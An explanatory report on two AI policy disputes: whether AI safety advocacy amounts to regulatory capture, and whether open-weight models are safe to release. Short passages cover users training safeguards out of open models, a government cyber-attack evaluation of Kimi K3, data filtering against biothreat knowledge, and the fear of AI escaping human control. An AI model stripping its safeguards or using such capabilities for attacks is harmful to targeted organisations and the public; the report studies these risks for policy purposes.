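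In 1983 Bruce Yandle explained how groups with very different motives can support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted the state to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups didn't need to coordinate, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

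R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers in Yandle's theory. It calls many of the advocates "undoubtedly sincere", and the theory works best if they are, so evidence of their sincerity can't refute it. R Street also has its own policy to promote, which is private governance by insurers and standards bodies.

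### How a safety rule could protect large companies

The AI version of the theory starts with a warning that advanced models could kill many people. Legislators respond by requiring a licence, or a set of tests and reports, before a company may release a model. Much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size, because start-ups and large companies both need lawyers, security staff and outside testers. Some start-ups then stay out of the market or sell themselves to a larger company. With fewer competitors, the remaining companies can charge more. If the extra profit exceeds what they spend on compliance, they gain overall from a rule that seemed to hurt them.

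Suppose compliance costs every company $2 million a year. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, and may well be more than its profit. For a company that takes in $10 billion, it is 0.02 per cent, which the company could recover by raising its prices by the same percentage if it lost no customers.

Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

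| Annual revenue | Cost if every company pays | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The exemption removes the start-up's disadvantage and gives it a slight edge. A company that grows past the $500 million threshold faces a new $2 million cost, but that is only 0.4 per cent of the threshold and would give companies little reason to stay small.

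A law that exempts companies below a threshold could still protect large companies. Legislators might lower the threshold later, though that is a prediction about a different law. A more serious possibility is that the law would affect exempt companies through their suppliers. Many start-ups build on open-weight models that a much larger developer releases for free. If the law stopped that developer from releasing its next model, even exempt start-ups would have to buy access from a company that keeps its models closed.

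The largest companies may also use the law against each other. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a big company may want to write its existing practices into law. It would then spend nothing extra, while its competitors paid to catch up. A size exemption would not prevent this, because all the companies involved are above the threshold.

A rule's effect on start-ups depends on what it requires as well as what it costs. An official can refuse a licence or leave an application unanswered for a year, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits. A duty to publish a safety plan carries no such risk. For frontier models, though, the cost of compliance is small compared with the cost of computing. A compliance cost of two million dollars would be 0.2 per cent of a billion-dollar training run. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the worry about rules shutting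 out newcomers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a single model costs a billion dollars.

### Who has made the charge

The charge became common after May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers, but many of those developers didn't believe him.

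That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who now invests in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of trying to capture AI regulation. Meta was giving its models away, and limits on open release would have hurt it. Wei and colleagues include LeCun among several corporate figures whose accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests.

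Also in October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows would steer Congress towards existential risk and licensing, which would suit leading AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. In December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

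Both arrangements give a funder's preferred experts access to legislators, but it is less clear which way they push policy. The former staffer Wei and colleagues interviewed thought technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. If so, a fellow who understands AI might talk a senator out of supporting a licensing scheme.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made the charge while serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was using fear as part of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that start-ups were among the company's most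 important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. His answer addresses the direct cost to start-ups, but not the possibility that Anthropic wanted to impose its own practices on OpenAI or Meta.

In July 2026 Sacks made the same charge against Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan a year earlier. Ball was a surprising target because he had himself argued against a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), partly because he thought special interests would capture it, which he noted can happen without any corruption. But he also wrote that technology companies had been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, and he worried more about teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens.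 In Abbott's terms, he feared that established professions would use the regulator to defend their jurisdictions.

Ball proposed that private bodies overseen by government should certify developers who choose to apply. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. A sceptic could call that protection a rent too, since it would be worth most to the companies with the most customers.

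### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views and complained that Coxon had not explained what anybody should do about the danger.

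Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at about 10 per cent. Ough (2026) recounts in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, soon called for action, and that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

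Parker Thayer, a researcher who investigates the political spending of charities, described Coxon's thread as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to win support for Democrats who wanted to regulate AI "into oblivion". Thayer had found that accounts belonging to well-known "doomers" spread the thread in its first minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show a post. He wrote that many of these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. He named Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets part of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Both men are investors in Anthropic.

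Elon Musk replied to Thayer that people had been preparing "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" for a long time, and that Coxon's post was only the match that lit the fire. Musk owns an AI company that competes with both of Coxon's former employers. Thayer works for the Capital Research Center in Washington, which says in Thayer (2024) that it supports a free market and limited government and depends on gifts from individuals, foundations and corporations.

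The investments Thayer identified are real conflicts of interest, and journalists are right to mention them whenever these donors' money pays for advocacy. But his conclusion doesn't follow from them. Investors in Anthropic would profit from a rule that burdens its competitors, but they would lose heavily if Congress regulated the AI industry out of existence. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose proposed ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic's most ambitious work. According to Ough, Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested to help steer a more careful company than OpenAI. That explanation may be self-serving, but it fits their other spending better than a plan to raise Anthropic's profits does.

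Coxon's finances also fit the capture theory badly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, which someone paid to advertise the company might have said too. But such a person would be unlikely to say, as Coxon did, that he feared it would compromise because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

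Coxon's announcement involved some coordination. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, notes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert guesses that Coxon also told safety groups in private chats and asked them to spread the thread, which is normal practice for such an announcement. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert calls this opportunistic use of the media rather than a capture tactic, mainly because nobody involved knew how far the post would travel. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he has little reason to protect people who warn about it.

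Later that month, in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argued that many safety advocates and AI researchers share an almost religious belief that superintelligence is coming. He objects that their remedy would give an unaccountable monopoly control of the technology, and that banning uncontrolled research would leave the public unable to study AI or defend itself. Petti doesn't accuse the advocates or researchers of lying, and his argument is better than Thayer's because it works even if nobody is acting for money. It applies to proposals that would limit advanced AI to a few approved companies, but much less to a law that only requires large developers to report their tests.

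Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) focuses on evaluators, the organisations that test companies' models for dangerous abilities. In its account, evaluators publish alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who report them, and public fear creates demand for more evaluators. The foundation campaigns against online censorship and fears that evaluators will end up deciding what AI systems may tell people. The paper's main target is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, including Anthropic's.

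If Congress required every frontier developer to accept outside evaluators, the evaluators' organisations would gain income and authority, whatever the effect on competition among AI companies. A size threshold would not remove their interest in such a rule. But financial auditors and aircraft inspectors also benefit from rules that require their work, and few people want to abolish them for it. The practical remedies are to keep evaluators' pay independent of their findings and to let several organisations check the same model.

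### The replies

Scott Alexander, whose blog has long been popular in the AI safety community, answered the critics in October with three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He is involved in the dispute himself, since he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

Alexander starts with experts who don't work for AI companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, who never worked at a big AI company, also began warning about it. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. LeCun,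 who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses their fears and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

He then shows that company leaders held these beliefs before they had companies. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

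Alexander finally argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells the public its product may kill everyone can't be sure that politicians will respond with a convenient licence. They may respond with a ban, as Sanders did, or with hostility, as the White House did.

These arguments refute the claim that executives invented the danger to make money. The documents from 2013 are especially good evidence because nobody could have written them with today's market in mind. But Alexander goes too far in concluding that every version of the charge is "clearly false". In Yandle's theory, the Baptists believe what they preach. Amodei could have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still prefer whichever safety law costs Anthropic least and OpenAI most.

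*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) looks at the accusers instead. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, picked out dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All nine spiked after Coxon resigned and Amodei published an essay calling for ways to slow, or "pace", the development of frontier AI.

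Johnston traces much of the activity to accounts with ties to the industry or the White House, including those of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political group it helps to fund. The White House also shared a post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But Musk, who had spoken of a psy op, joined Amodei and Altman in endorsing some way of pacing development.

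The study shows that people with money at stake were prominent in the backlash. It can't show what share of all criticism came from them, because Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks. A spike doesn't prove coordination either, since unconnected critics would also have reacted to the biggest AI story of the month. Johnston acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties and that safety groups are also well funded. He writes that the accusation of a paid campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets. If he is right, there is reason to distrust both campaigns.

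### Who pays for advocacy

Donors to AI safety spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on research, careers and policy work aimed at elite institutions. More recently, they have started to pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online video makers to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid for a video on someone else's YouTube channel. The video got 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on ControlAI's own channel combined.

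The industry's political spending is larger. Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman backed with large donations, raised more than $100 million for the 2026 elections, and Meta set up its own political groups. Sacks started another after leaving the White House. These groups call the safety community "doomers" and warn that regulation will favour Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened their argument in February 2026, when it donated $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is more direct evidence of a company funding the case for regulation than anything in Thayer's thread.

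Andreessen Horowitz would gain if its start-ups avoided new costs, Meta if it could release models freely, and Anthropic if its competitors had to match its precautions. Effective altruist donors hold Anthropic shares but also fund groups that want to halt its work. The ethics community has much less money to spend. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the spending by rival camps has polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

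Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he thinks that many are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly. If so, the companies' influence makes the movement's demands milder. That would lead to weak rules and count as capture in the wider sense that Wei and colleagues use.

### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of the three thought that AI companies weren't yet trying this. Most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured.

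The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed most often said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda (15 interviews) and lobbying (13), followed by influencing academic research (10). Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If so, a company may get credit for wanting a safety law while its lobbyists work to weaken it.

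Seventeen interviews can show which dangers informed people worry about, but not how often those dangers occur. Wei was then a fellow at RAND, a think tank that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, so a critic of the safety movement might question the choice of experts. The interviews also took place before Congress or the states had passed much AI law, which may have made the experts more worried about too little regulation.

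*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use the language of safety to avoid binding rules, drawing on what they submitted to governments and what they published about their own safety methods. OpenAI and Anthropic present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. But they also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed legislation, and together the two claims favour self-regulation. In 2024, responding to California's SB 1047, Amodei gave the science's "nascency" as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

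Openness can serve the same purpose. In 2021, Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law included an exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions in California. In Krueger's terms, an exemption can also be a rent if a company gets it through political effort and its competitors still have to follow the rule.

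Yew and Judge both belong to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a leading safety research group, so their criticism comes from within the field. They don't claim that safety tests are useless or that companies are insincere about them. Their evidence shows how an argument could weaken a law, but not how much the argument changed any legislator's mind. They compare company-backed evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their bonds, and worry that evaluators will be too lenient, while the Foundation for Freedom Online suspects them of being too alarmist. Publishing test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests would help with both problems.

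Metcalf comes closer to Sacks's position. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He asks for caution, describes the injustices that captured safety rules could create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. He is describing what could happen, and doesn't show that any existing AI rule is captured. Caution also carries a risk, because if legislators wait until they fully understand AI, the companies may by then be rich enough to block the rules that turn out to be necessary.

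*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study from the ethics community, lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. Companies normally use these arguments to resist rules rather than demand them. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The news would also be less likely to report a company quietly shaping a safety law to hurt a competitor than one attacking the law openly.

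*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI, to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can supply. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. But companies with access to private meetings may not need to cite much evidence in their public comments to influence regulators.

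Tran and colleagues also repeat political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes without resulting from capture. An agency may adopt a company's proposal because it is sensible. To show capture, an investigator would have to find out what officials planned before the company approached them, what they changed afterwards, and whether the change made the public worse off.

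### Belief, interest and effect

A person can sincerely believe a warning, profit from it, and still have no influence on the law. Critics accuse Anthropic more often than any other company, and the evidence on its beliefs is the clearest. Amodei's record since 2013 makes it very unlikely that he made up the danger to sell a product.

Anthropic would gain financially from a law that made competitors run the tests it already runs, but would lose from a ban on superintelligence or a long compulsory pause. Its warnings also set the White House against it, which is a serious problem for a company that wants government contracts.

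Anthropic argued in 2024 for a less prescriptive California bill and in 2025 supported a law that exempts smaller companies. A company trying to keep start-ups out of the market would be expected to ask for the opposite. But both choices are compatible with the milder kind of capture that Yew and Judge describe, in which a company helps ensure that the law requires little more than the company already does.

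Congress has not created a federal licence for AI models, and none of the main frontier AI bills of 2026 had become law by early December. The market also doesn't yet look like Stigler's airline industry. According to R Street, five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. R Street says this competition is why established companies would want protection, but it also means that they haven't got it so far.

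## What does the open-source community claim, and how well does it hold up?

The open-source community argues that control of AI by a few companies is itself a danger, and that a model becomes safer when many people can inspect it. This claim to authority is unusual because open-source advocates say no group should have the exclusive right to examine and correct a model, whereas ethics and safety researchers each want officials to rely on a particular kind of expert.

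### What inspection can find

The belief in inspection comes from software, where it has a mixed record. Volunteers and companies constantly find and repair faults in open code. But few people read the public code of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web relied on, and the Heartbleed flaw sat in it for about two years until researchers reported it in 2014.

Models are harder to inspect than programs. A programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, but a model's weights are billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read line by line. Fixes to models also spread less well. People install a software patch because the flaw endangers them, but someone who wants to use a model for an attack has no reason to switch to a safer version.

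An open model's size limits who can examine it. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Just holding it in memory would take about twenty data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that several kinds of interpretability, security and safety research need public model weights. When a company retires a closed model, outside researchers can no longer repeat experiments on it. A closed model's filters can also interfere with research, for example when researchers want to simulate online behavior that includes toxic speech.

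### The letters of 2023 and 2026

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out at the end of October 2023, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They wanted more independent research, better tools for regulators and lower barriers for new developers.

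The 1,821 people who signed did so as individuals and acknowledged that they disagreed about how to release and manage open models. Ethics researchers were prominent among them, including Buolamwini, Abeba Birhane, Deborah Raji and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. People with a commercial interest were also prominent, including LeCun, then at Meta; Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral; and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz.

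The 2026 letter was a response to events in Washington. In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories were all organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz.

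Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories by 2 August. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270, including Amazon and EleutherAI.

Most of the letter is about business. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups build on advanced models without training their own, make developers compete, and save customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that a handful of closed systems would create single points of failure. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers,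 invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

The companies' 2026 letter acknowledges risk more specifically than the 2023 statement, which did not mention that developers lose control of a model once they release it. But the letter does not use the word "accountability", which the 2023 signatories named among their objectives. Those signatories also called openness a "global priority", while the companies wrote about American leadership.

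Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). AI Now and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that defines open-source software, did not sign either, although Kak and OSI's Stefano Maffulli had signed in 2023. Neither did Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which make some of the strongest open-weight models. Some of these organisations may not have received an invitation, and a person can sign a statement that their employer would not.

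### A community or a coalition?

Forlini doubts much of the high-minded language around the letter because everyone who spoke against the ban had a business reason to oppose it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and two of its big customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to rely on it less. Replit, which sells programming tools, builds on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap. OpenAI may mainly want to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer.

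None of this makes the letter's arguments wrong, but it helps predict who will defend openness when doing so becomes expensive. The letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it without changing their business, just as the heads of AI companies could sign the extinction statement in 2023. Both companies offer some open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. EleutherAI, by contrast, has published training data and code along with its weights.

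Yandle's account of Baptists and bootleggers fits this alliance as well as it fits the alliance supporting safety rules. Volunteers believe in openness as a principle, chip makers profit from it, and both can oppose a ban. They would probably disagree about a law requiring developers to publish their training data. Many volunteers and ethics researchers would welcome such a law, but few of the large companies would.

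A company's signature is also weak evidence of its employees' views. Four days after the letter, employees of frontier AI companies published a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" the development of automated AI research. Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist among more than 1,300 signatories. Someone could consistently support both documents if they wanted weaker models released openly and frontier development slowed, but the petition's concern about speed does not appear in the letter.

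### How to measure marginal risk

Any useful tool can help a criminal, so the case against open release depends on its marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues measure against both closed models and existing tools. The paper's 25 co-authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI as well as academics, so some had a stake in the answer. They proposed six steps, which they applied to the automated search for flaws in software:

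1. Identify the threat. The analyst states who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Assess the existing risk. Attackers had automated tools long before language models, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
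3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used an open model in this way. The developer of a closed model can watch its users, but it can't easily tell an attacker from a security engineer, because both ask for flaws.
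5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Language models were already helping a popular fuzzer to test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the latest tools and invest in using them, and that improved models won't sharply tip the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences poor. People had already made many such images with Photoshop and earlier AI tools, but they can adapt an open image model to a particular victim, run it on a laptop and get round its restrictions.

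They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. The six may still be right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

The framework has limits, most of which its creators acknowledge. It doesn't compare the risks of release with the benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its creators also left out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, which many safety researchers fear most.

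### The safety community's reply

Safety researchers start from the fact that nobody can undo the release of an open model. A company that finds a danger in its closed model can block users, add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can ask websites to stop distributing the file, but can't recall the copies. Wrongly publishing a model is therefore a permanent mistake, while a company that wrongly holds one back loses some months of benefit and can publish it later.

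Users can also remove a model's safeguards. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted hostile prompts. It noted that people who run such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards, however robust those safeguards are. Kapoor and colleagues accept that users can train safeguards away, but note that closed models have a similar problem when their developers let customers retrain them.

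O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried a different safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between open-source and safety researchers that included EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data, so the models had much less knowledge of these threats to recover. The filtered models withstood long attempts to retrain them, but they could still use such information when someone supplied it, so filtering is a partial remedy.

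The margin also grows as models improve. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models averaged 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

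The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 its initial access, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. It also doesn't show that criminals have used K3. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker would have to get past, so the gap in ability probably overstates how much more useful the closed models are to a criminal.

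By 2026, the reassuring answer at step four needed revising, and the assumption at step six held only for a limited time. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Defenders with access to the best closed models had about a four-month head start on anyone who could download GLM-5.2.

If analysts using the framework compare each new model with the open models already available, every release can also look harmless while the total risk climbs. Ten releases that each raised the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent would together raise it by 63 per cent. Analysts would see the increase if they compared each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

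In a blog post on 27 July, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic had refused to sign the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

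Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and pointed out that it had never released one. Anthropic does have a commercial reason to favour tests that would be harder for open models to pass, since their developers can't rely on monitoring users. But the companies that signed the letter accept that a developer loses control of released weights. They dispute whether that loss outweighs the benefits to defenders, and the answer may well differ between software, which engineers can sometimes repair in days, and disease.

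### Audits and power

Ethics researchers are divided over openness. Those who signed the 2023 statement saw openness as a way to hold companies accountable. Mozilla (2024) also argued that it helps protect rights and freedoms when announcing a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

An auditor who has the weights can test a model as often as necessary without the developer's permission. Not every audit needs the weights, though. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru measured the error rates of closed commercial programs. To find out how a bias got into a model, researchers often need its training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish. An auditor also can't learn from the weights how the developer treated the workers who prepared the data.

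David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a broader objection in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that even the most open AI systems do little to change who holds power. Outsiders can study, reuse and extend such a system, but they lack the computing power, data and labour needed to build a rival, and the means to reach a large market. Companies can also gain from what they give away. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, free software for building models, encouraged outside developers to produce work that those companies could easily use.

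West helps run AI Now, and Amba Kak of the same institute signed the 2023 statement. The two positions are compatible because a model can be useful to auditors without weakening the company that made it. Kapoor and colleagues also expected open models to increase competition among applications but leave the markets for chips and computing as concentrated as before. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all signed the 2026 letter, which fits this expectation because they sell chips or rent out computing.

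Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample. According to Scientific American, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained that publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines. A developer short of chips could therefore challenge richer American rivals, and customers gained a cheaper alternative. Open release shifted some power from one group of AI developers to another but did not reduce the power of data centre owners.

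### Who may call a model open source?

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one.

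OSI's definition is boundary-work, used mainly for what Gieryn calls expulsion, which means denying a rival's claim to a label. Meta called its Llama models open source, but their licence prohibited some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Llama did not meet OSI's definition, while EleutherAI's Pythia models did. Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI.

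Some critics also wanted OSI to adopt a stricter rule, arguing that a model without its training data is like a program without its source code. OSI didn't require the data itself because developers can't always share it legally, as with medical records. This compromise excluded Llama without limiting open-source AI to the few models whose developers can publish everything.

As with the boundary of science, no fact about the technology determines what counts as open source. But the label attracts volunteers and customers, and it can exempt developers from some duties under the EU's AI Act. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has no trademark on the phrase "open source", so it has to persuade others to accept its definition.

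Critics accuse companies of "openwashing" when they call a model open source but withhold what others would need to study or rebuild it. *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, 2024) compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licence, and found that many supposedly open-source models were open-weight at best. Withholding data is not always deceptive, since a developer may have promised privacy to the people the data describes. The accusation is fair when a company calls a model open source to claim trust or legal exemptions it hasn't earned.

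The title of the 2026 letter avoids this fault by referring to open weights, and the signatories define the term accurately. But they begin with the software pioneers of the 1980s and cite the record of open-source code as evidence that open models will be safe, even though that record comes from programs whose source code people could read and rebuild.

### What Chinese models changed

In 2023 the dispute was largely about whether companies such as Meta should publish their models. By 2026 Chinese developers were publishing the strongest open models. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model to date, though it still trailed the leading American models. K3 followed eight months later, and in Moonshot's own tests it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5. Moonshot published K3's weights on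 27 July, three days after Huang shared the letter.

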